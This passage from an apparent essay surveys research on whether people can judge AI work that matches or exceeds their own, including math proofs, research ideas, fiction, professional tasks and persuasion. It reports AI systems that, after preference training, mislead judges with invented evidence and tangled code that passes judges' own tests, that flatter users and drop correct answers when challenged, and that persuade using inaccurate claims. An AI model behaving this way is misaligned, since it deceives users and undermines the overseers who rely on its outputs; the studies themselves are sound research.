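Mathematics provides evidence for both sides. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

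Many of the proofs, but not all, come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A reader can trust those steps without following them, but still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is new or interesting. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results in a smaller set OpenAI released earlier in the year had complete Lean proofs.

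Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Experts have to read the rest, and OpenAI warns that some of those may contain errors. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Experts usually need months or years to review major results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

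A mathematician may still find it far easier to check one of these proofs than to discover it. But checking it takes her more than three hours, which is longer than the model takes to produce it. This is a problem for training, which needs a great many judgements. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of rating long olympiad proofs for training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

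The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A sign error is easy to confirm once someone points to the line. The corrections show that some errors were found quickly, but not how many remain.

### From formal proofs to safety arguments

Other kinds of work vary at least as much. The times below for summaries come from Saunders and colleagues. The rest are rough estimates, except those for major mathematical results.

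| Work | What the judge must do | Time for one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run the checker, then confirm that the theorem is the one intended | Minutes for the steps, longer for the statement |
| Informal proof | Follow every step and notice what is missing | Hours for a competition problem, months or years for a major result |
| Code with tests | Run the tests and consider what they leave out | Seconds or minutes |
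| Code without tests | Read the code and think of inputs that would break it | Hours or weeks |
| Summary | Compare it with the original, looking for mistakes and omissions | Up to about ten minutes |
| Fiction | Read it | Minutes for a short story, days for a novel |
| Business plan | Predict what customers and competitors will do | An hour to form an opinion, years to find out |
| Safety argument | Look for any way to cause harm that the argument overlooks | No natural end |

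The same piece of work can belong in two rows, depending on what the judge checks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly check whether it works. Checking whether it leaks private messages belongs closer to the row for code without tests.

The most demanding example of Wentworth's case is a safety argument, which tries to show that a system won't cause serious harm. Trials can help, but to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, its developers would need about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure. Even then, they would have evidence only about conditions like those in the trials.

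### What makes a judgement easy

Judging tends to be easy when flaws are local, consequences arrive quickly, the output is short and somebody can state the standard.

A judge can confirm a local flaw, such as an unsatisfied clause in a 3-SAT puzzle, by looking in one place. Omissions are harder to spot, because a summary that leaves out the main point may contain no faulty sentence, and the judge has to know the original to see that something is missing. A business plan can also fail because its prices are too low for the staff it proposes to hire, even if the prices and the staffing each look reasonable on their own.

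A judge can check an opinion and improve it when the consequences come quickly. A programmer who wrongly expects a function to work finds out when she runs it. Zhao and colleagues had to wait for later papers to learn which limitations mattered, and they note that people's ratings of research proposals don't reliably predict how the research turns out. A judge of business plans has the same difficulty, and may rate hundreds more before a company fails.

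Longer outputs take more time to judge and have more places where a flaw could be. Length seems to affect models too. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, they made most of their selection mistakes when the options were long. Judges can sometimes sample a long output, such as by checking twenty entries in a table of 5,000, but this gives only a rough idea of how common errors are and will almost certainly miss a single disastrous one.

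A stated standard lets different judges look for the same thing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed one to tell whether the errors they planted had spoiled an answer. They checked a sample by hand and found that 92% of the errors in technical and mathematical answers had done so, compared with 59% in creative writing. Reversing cause and effect ruins an explanation of inflation, but it may not ruin a story. If a story is meant only to please its readers, they can judge it easily without being able to say what they want.

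Developers can sometimes give a task the features that make judging easier. Once a proof is translated into Lean, a computer can quickly check it against an exact standard, and its length hardly matters to the person relying on it. Tests do something similar for a program, but only for the behavior they cover. A business plan can't be translated into a form that a computer can check in this way, though a company can try the idea in one shop before opening fifty.

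## Whether people can tell better from worse when the work matches or exceeds their own

Trying an idea out also shows how well people judged it beforehand. Several recent studies have tested experts' judgement this way, or compared it with other people's, without training any model on the ratings.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came closest to testing prejudgement directly. In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing had scored research ideas without knowing which came from other experts and which from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then had 43 people each carry out one idea, 19 from human experts and 24 from the AI. Participants named the topics they preferred, and the researchers assigned the ideas at random. Participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments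 and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

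Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI's ideas more than a point higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness. That lead disappeared once they saw the results. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

The human ideas' final lead is much less certain. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but four or five reviews of the same paper are hardly independent. When each idea counts once, the lead could easily be due to chance. So the study is good evidence that experts had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI's ideas were worse.

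The first set of scores was biased in the sense used earlier, because something about the AI's proposals raised their scores without making the research better. A policy trained on those scores would have learned to write more proposals like the AI's, which would not have improved results and might have made them worse. Silver and Sutton worry about the opposite mistake, where a good idea looks bad beforehand, as AlphaGo's move 37 did.

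The initial scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out best. Most correlated only weakly with the scores given after the experiments, and the AI ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to excite them less than the other AI ideas afterwards. This may be saturation, with experts unable to tell which of several plausible proposals will work. But noise would also weaken the correlations, and they are imprecise because the groups had only 19 and 24 ideas.

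Reviewers' comments explain much of the change. Those who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be "exciting enough to get published" if experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers looked at whether the method had improved anything, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers could have found some of these faults in the proposals. For example, one AI idea used different measures from earlier work on the same problem, but nobody objected at the proposal stage.

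Reviewers also gave some proposals credit for planned work that was never done. One reviewer had praised an AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the person who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money. Six of the AI's ideas, and none of the human ones, lost a human evaluation in this way. Si and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without those six.

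The later scores are still opinions, although a reviewer who scores effectiveness after an experiment is partly reporting its results. Different reviewers may also have been stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. That could explain why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6, but not easily why the AI ideas' score fell by 2.0. All the ideas were for ways of prompting language models that a person could test within three months, so the result may not hold for larger projects.

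### Trained readers and general readers

No experiment can settle which of two pieces of fiction is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online to choose between excerpts. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and written in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. Neither group knew whether a person or an AI had written it. The 28 writers had also written the human excerpts, but never judged their own.

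The researchers produced some of the AI excerpts by giving ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini the same instructions the human writers received. For the others, they first fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

The study reports odds ratios, which here make preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human writer's odds, which gives the square of the AI's odds. Trained readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the prompted AI's writing therefore means that the AI won about 26.5% of these comparisons, since (0.265 / 0.735)² = 0.13. The table converts the other results the same way.

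| Share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

General readers rated the quality of the prompted AI's writing above that of the human writing, while trained readers rated it below. A reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would score the AI excerpts about 0.3 higher than the human ones, and one fitted to the trained readers' choices would score them about 1.0 lower, so the direction in which training pushed the model would depend on which group's choices developers used.

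General readers also often disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is zero when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and one when they always agree. On quality, kappa was 0.08 for general readers and 0.41 for trained readers. The general readers' choices therefore mostly reflected noise or individual taste. They also shared a slight preference for the AI, which pooling more votes wouldn't remove.

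Whether that lean is an error depends on what the writing is for. People who disagree about whether a passage is moving may both be right about their own reactions, unlike people who disagree about a fact, which they can check. General readers' votes would be suitable for training a model meant only to please those readers, but not one meant to write stories that a literary magazine's editors would print.

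Still, part of the difference may come from what trained readers notice. The more strongly an automatic detector identified an excerpt as AI writing, the less trained readers liked it, and this effect was much weaker for general readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers. The votes can't show whether general readers lacked the experience to notice the clichés, which would be a kind of saturation, or noticed them and didn't mind, which would be a difference in taste.

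Trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI's excerpts over their colleagues' more often than not, and they agreed with one another on quality more than before, with a kappa of 0.67. Evidently they could still agree on which writing they preferred when they judged it slightly better than their peers' work. This is evidence against the idea that people can't tell better from worse above the level of their own work. It doesn't show how far above that level they can judge, because the AI won only 58% of the comparisons on quality and the excerpts were short enough to read in a couple of minutes.

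### Professionals grading professional work

Most paid work is longer than a 450-word text and can go wrong in more ways. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and film editors. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared a professional's finished work with a model's, without labels showing which was which. A task took a professional about seven hours, and comparing two pieces of work took a grader more than an hour.

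Two graders who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with either side. Ignoring ties, graders would agree at this rate if each independently reached the correct verdict 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. Graders who share mistakes could agree just as often while being less accurate. Some disagreement also reflects legitimate differences in taste, since graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness.

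In a follow-up, other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead. The largest group found it usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% called it bad or worse, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. A wrong diagnosis is plainly an error, which a grader may or may not catch, but preferring one usable report to another may well be a matter of taste.

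Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Agreement could have fallen as models improved because graders could no longer see differences in quality, or because the models' work had become nearly equal to the professionals'. Once models clearly overtake the professionals, agreement should rise again only if graders can still see quality at that level.

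The scores have risen since the original study, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 *GDPval* poster reports roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures are hard to interpret here because they count ties as successes. Graders who could no longer see any difference would call every comparison a tie and give the model a perfect score. Graders also compared each model's work with the same human work, so the figures don't show whether they could tell GPT-5.5's work from GPT-5.4's, which matters more for training.

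### Layout and substance

*GDPval* also shows how much presentation can matter to experienced judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for its layouts. GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly, and when it lost, formatting was the main reason. For instance, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, check its work for mistakes, and be less wordy. The squares disappeared, and graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

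A preference for tidy files can be reasonable, since a client can't present slides with the text cut off, however good the analysis. It becomes bias when a neat layout outweighs a mistake that matters more to the client. The study didn't test for this, which would require pairs of reports in which the better-looking one contained a known error.

Presentation can also hurt a model. If anything, the polish of the prompted AI's prose seems to have helped it a little with general readers, but its clichés hurt it with trained readers. A policy that learns to imitate the superficial features of good work will therefore do better with some judges than others, and it may do best with the least experienced.

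Judges can to some extent separate presentation from substance when asked to score them separately. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had experts score models' business advice on knowledge of the field, local detail, reasoning, communication and practicality. Models did relatively well on communication and worst on reasoning, so fluent writing didn't simply raise the other scores to match. Communication scores also correlated least with the others. All five scores were still correlated, which might mean that a good first impression influenced every score or just that good answers tend to be good in several ways.

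### Business advice with a checklist

The *EuroExec* study is the clearest recent case of experts still finding models' work well below their own. The company Sovrano AI recruited 47 people with European business experience, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. For each question, the writer also listed five to ten things a good answer had to cover, such as consulting the works council before a German company changes its staffing. Two experts independently graded the answers of six models, and each expert needed about five hours per question.

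An answer passed if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least three out of five on the general scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on 51.3%. The authors also answered 33 of the questions themselves, and the graders judged these answers without knowing their source. The authors' answers passed 92.4% of the time, and graders ranked them above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

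So each model was ahead of the human expert in at most 26% of rankings. On *GDPval*, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 85% of comparisons. *GDPval* aimed for a representative range of work, whereas *EuroExec* rewrote each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. This selected for requirements that language models tend to miss, and the people who wrote the human answers had also written those requirements.

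The human lead is therefore a poor guide to how models do on ordinary business questions. It is better evidence that the judges could tell when an answer lacked something important, even if it read well. The checklist probably helped them a lot. On the general scores, the human answers averaged 4.33 out of five, and Fable 5 averaged 4.15 on nearly the same questions. But the human answers met 95% of the checklist, while Fable 5 met 62% across the full set. A rater who gave only a general score, without knowing what to look for, might have seen little difference between them.

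Individual graders again disagreed often. Arnal and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.34 between two graders' orderings of the same answers, meaning they put about 67% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. When the researchers instead ordered the answers by how much of the checklist each grader thought they met, agreement rose only to about 72%. Taste should have mattered less in this second ordering, because the graders were applying the same written requirements. The small improvement suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement came from error or from requirements that two people could read differently.

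Much of this disagreement averaged out over many questions. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in almost the same order, and about 100 to 150 questions were enough to establish that order reliably. The disagreement looks like noise around a real difference in quality, and there is no sign that the graders had reached the limit of what they could judge. But the models' answers were mostly worse than the experts', so the study hardly tests whether people can judge work that is better than their own.

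### Researchers reviewing an AI's answer to their own question

A researcher who has spent months on a question is unusually well placed to judge someone else's answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such researchers as judges in what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes in the data given to a model that works on tables. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

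The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from one to six, they gave the paper on personas a two and the paper on tables a one, and rated their own confidence at four and five out of five. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers were impressed by the literature searches but found the choice of data unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the paper on tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

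That objection is about an error, which anyone who understands the argument can confirm. Readers can also confirm that both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Other complaints, such as limited interest and dense writing, depend more on taste. The reviewers may also have been harder on these papers than on a colleague's, because they knew an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. They also co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that other experts can check them.

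AI judges found many of the same faults during the six days. One noted that the personas paper relied on hand-picked traits, also one of the human reviewer's main criticisms. But the AI judges listed the most damaging problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The human experts contributed partly by recognizing which faults were fatal.

Kirgis and colleagues preferred the original authors to ordinary conference reviewers because conference reviewers are so inconsistent. They cite the same NeurIPS experiments that Leike found encouraging, but emphasize that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is compatible with the 77% agreement that impressed Leike. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of the papers and they disagree on 23%. Then 11.5% of all papers are accepted by only the first committee, which is 46% of the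 papers it accepted.

Two rejections can't show how good a paper would have to be before the original authors could no longer judge it reliably. Someone who rejected every AI paper would have reached the same verdicts, though they might have struggled to give such specific reasons. A harder test would mix in an agent's paper at least as good as the authors' own and hide which was which.

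## What models trained on human preferences have shown

Nobody trained a model on those reviewers' verdicts, and judges may do worse once a model has learned to produce outputs they like. Since 2020, researchers have compared models trained this way with people, and in a few cases have checked the models' outputs against known answers.

### Passing the people who wrote the examples

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Labelers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings, and 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

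A larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, did even better. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, but it still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Labelers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the human ones. Although it was trained only on Reddit, it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

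The human summaries may have been fairly easy to beat. In the news dataset, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary, which suggests that such reference summaries can be quite poor. The Reddit users who wrote summaries were not the raters, so the policy outperformed the people it first copied, but not necessarily its judges. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford an equally large set of carefully written summaries for a model to copy, so some of the advantage over imitation may come from better data.

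*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing the skill ceiling because contractors wrote the human answers for the project. OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, quoting their sources, and the model learned to copy what they did. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers and used most of them to fit a reward model.

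The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred it to the demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and to a single answer from the copying model 68% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across both comparisons, the copying model alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time. Selecting answers by their predicted ratings therefore took the system from clearly below the demonstrators to slightly above them.

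The model's 56% win rate against human demonstrators is good evidence against a skill ceiling. The demonstrators used the same browser as the model and followed much the same criteria as the people who compared the answers. The lead is small, so the result doesn't show how far a policy could surpass the people it learned from.

Neither project could detect a limit set by the judges' competence, because the same kind of judge rated answers for training and evaluated the final model. Nakano and colleagues didn't directly measure how often WebGPT produced subtle fabrications, because they found that labelers had trouble spotting them.

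Nakano and colleagues made the labelers' job easier by asking them whether an answer's quoted sources supported it, which takes much less expertise than finding out whether the answer is true. But a model can gain approval by picking sources that sound convincing and leaving out the rest. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed.

The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one failure, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, whereas GPT-3 had declined to comment. The researchers suspect the cause was that the questions differed from WebGPT's training questions, nearly all of which came from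 the Reddit forum. Still, WebGPT narrowly beat people by its judges' standard but did worse than people on questions that target common human mistakes.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval with correctness on two tasks, hiding the right answers from the judges. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a competition problem. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and the researchers used an average of 34 tests to check whether a program was correct.

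The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models of about seven billion parameters. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For each task, they then asked people to judge the models' outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without saying which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The ten judges of the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests.

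| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Judges approved more outputs in all three cases, but correctness barely improved, and with the Arena reward it fell by 1.8 percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise of 24.1 points in the first row, for example, can't come from a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, judges were wrong about 58.5% of its outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

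Training had made the models better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, a model might switch partway through from defending one answer to defending the other, and judges noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One judge accepted a wrong answer about the finances of academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it.

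Wrong programs also came to have fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges who couldn't follow the code relied on tests. In one case, a judge quickly found the fault in an early program because it was in a clearly named function. That program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests. The later program passed only 26.8% of them, but it passed every test the judge wrote.

Between 71% and 76% of judges on the reading task got worse, as did 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The program judges also spent slightly more time on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests. But there were only ten program judges, so the statistical evidence that their error rates rose is weak (p = 0.049).

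The programming result is also not really about ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The correlation between the rule's results and a judge's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two judges' verdicts (0.63). The rule therefore imitated these judges fairly well, but a developer with no raters and poor tests would have trained the same model.

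Another objection is that the judges had too little time. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the judges had three minutes and used all of it. They therefore did much worse than people can without the rush, as the people who settled the right answers had shown. But time pressure during rating can't be the full explanation, because the first reward was based on ratings of arguments by people with no time limit, and training on those ratings still produced a policy that misled the hurried judges.

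Judges in the study also evaluated one output at a time, whereas raters in RLHF usually compare two. The payment scheme discouraged judges from answering that they were unsure, which may have raised the number of wrong approvals overall, but it applied equally before and after training.

These results partly support Casper and colleagues' argument that training a model beyond what its judge can assess can make it worse. Measured correctness stayed roughly flat, but the wrong outputs became harder to catch, so anyone relying on the model was worse off unless they checked its work by some other means.

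### Agreeing with the user

Users often reveal what they think, and agreeing with them is an easy way to win approval. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes answers less accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

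To see whether ratings encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that people had made for Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, which would discourage models from agreeing with users who are wrong.

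No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But training on a 56% preference would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of answer by about eleven with β, the weight of the drift penalty, set to 0.1.

Training on human preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model used to train Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong suggestions. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work and to repeat their mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. It had done both to some extent before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

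In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models fresh from their initial training on text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But later training usually starts with imitating good answers, so this difference doesn't by itself show that ratings are responsible.

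In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before release had looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

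Several things changed at once, so OpenAI's account can't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did. If the account is broadly right, it is a problem for Silver and Sutton, who include "likes" among their grounded signals. These users rated answers after receiving them, but someone who enjoyed praise for a business idea might not find out for months that the idea was bad.

Some researchers think the term sycophancy has become too loose. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring it and object that studies don't examine how people perceive the responses. This objection matters more for questions of taste, where a user may reasonably want an assistant to defer, than for cases where an assistant abandons a correct fact.

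Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a persuasive answer that supported a misconception and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers had no internet access and were judging someone else's conversation, so the set-up didn't present the misconception as their own. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

### When the reaction is the goal

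Persuasion aims to change the listener's mind, so the listener's reaction directly measures success, even if the listener isn't persuasive. If training on human reactions can take a model well past human skill, persuasion should be one of the easiest places to see it.

AI systems have outperformed human experts at persuading people by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. AI systems moved it another 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, where people could keep a £1 bonus or give it away, AI raised donations to a charity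 by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

The systems were ordinary commercial models instructed to supply information, and the researchers gave them no training in persuasion. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they said. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

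In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what training on reactions adds. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. For comparison, they trained some models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.

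| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Copying persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26, not significant |
| Choosing replies by predicted reaction (open models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted reaction (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |

Training models to copy conversations that had persuaded people had almost no effect. Selecting outputs by people's predicted reactions made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This fits the view that a signal about which output is better can improve a model more than examples can. But on commercial models, selection increased persuasiveness by only about a seventh of the lead that such models later had over elite debaters, and a single instruction to use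 facts increased it more.

Training on reactions, at least as these researchers tested it, therefore explains little of AI's lead. The general preference training that commercial models receive may explain more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the two apparently differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The researchers could not see OpenAI's methods, so the cause could be ratings or something else.

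The newer GPT-4o's claims were also less accurate, by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing replies by predicted reaction lowered accuracy in the open models too, by 2.2 points, while copying persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate evidence was no more convincing. More likely, a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong, and listeners' reactions don't discourage this.

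In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. Listeners' reactions therefore measure persuasion well but are nearly useless as a measure of truth, and a developer who used them to train a model to give advice would be rewarding persuasiveness rather than accuracy.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people the researchers could reach had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward model fitted to immediate reactions would mostly select for changes of mind that don't last.

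### Ratings and right answers on the same task

The most direct way to measure what a model loses by learning from ratings is to train the same model separately on ratings and on correct answers. Wen and colleagues did this as a check on their main experiment. Correctness rose when they rewarded correct answers, which showed that the training method worked and the models had room to improve, but the rewards in the main experiment hadn't produced that improvement.

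Judges' approval rose only slightly or even fell on the 160 questions per task that the researchers rechecked. On the reading task, this was partly because the reward depended only on the choice of answer. Training therefore did not reward the model for arguing well, and judges who found its arguments unconvincing often said they were unsure. A developer who picked between the two reading models by approval would probably have chosen the one whose accuracy had not improved.

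Wrong approvals also rose much less than under the other rewards, and judges of programs became better calibrated. However, only the reading task compares human ratings with right answers. The programming task compares two easy tests with the full set, so it shows the value of thorough checking but provides little evidence about human judges.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison without further training. They instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, the chosen answer still endorsed the misconception in about 75% of the hardest cases. With an ideal selector that always picked a truthful answer if there was one, the figure was about 25%, presumably because the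 model had produced no correction in those cases. In about half of the hardest cases, then, the model had written at least one answer that corrected the user, but the reward model gave its highest score to one that didn't.

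## Whether reward models rank outputs better than any they were trained on

In that test, a reward model, not a person, passed over the correction. If training works, a policy's outputs soon become better than most of those the judges compared, so the reward model has to rank outputs of a quality that was rare or absent in its training data.

Suppose judges can reliably rank essays only up to the standard of a good student's. A reward model trained on their choices might learn what makes one essay better than another in a way that still holds for professional writing. Training a policy with that reward model could then produce essays better than the judges can reliably rank, though the judges couldn't confirm the improvement. But if the reward model's scores stop tracking quality above the level of the essays in its training data, the policy may stop improving or get worse, even where the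 judges could still tell good essays from bad.

Developers could test a reward model trained on mediocre essays by having it score equally mediocre essays from another school, or essays by a professional. The harshest test is to have it score 10,000 essays and keep only the one it scores highest, because an essay can get the top score by being excellent or by having some feature that the model overrates. Training a policy against a reward model involves this kind of selection, so a good result on new essays of familiar quality is weak evidence that training will go well.

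### Agents that outplayed their examples

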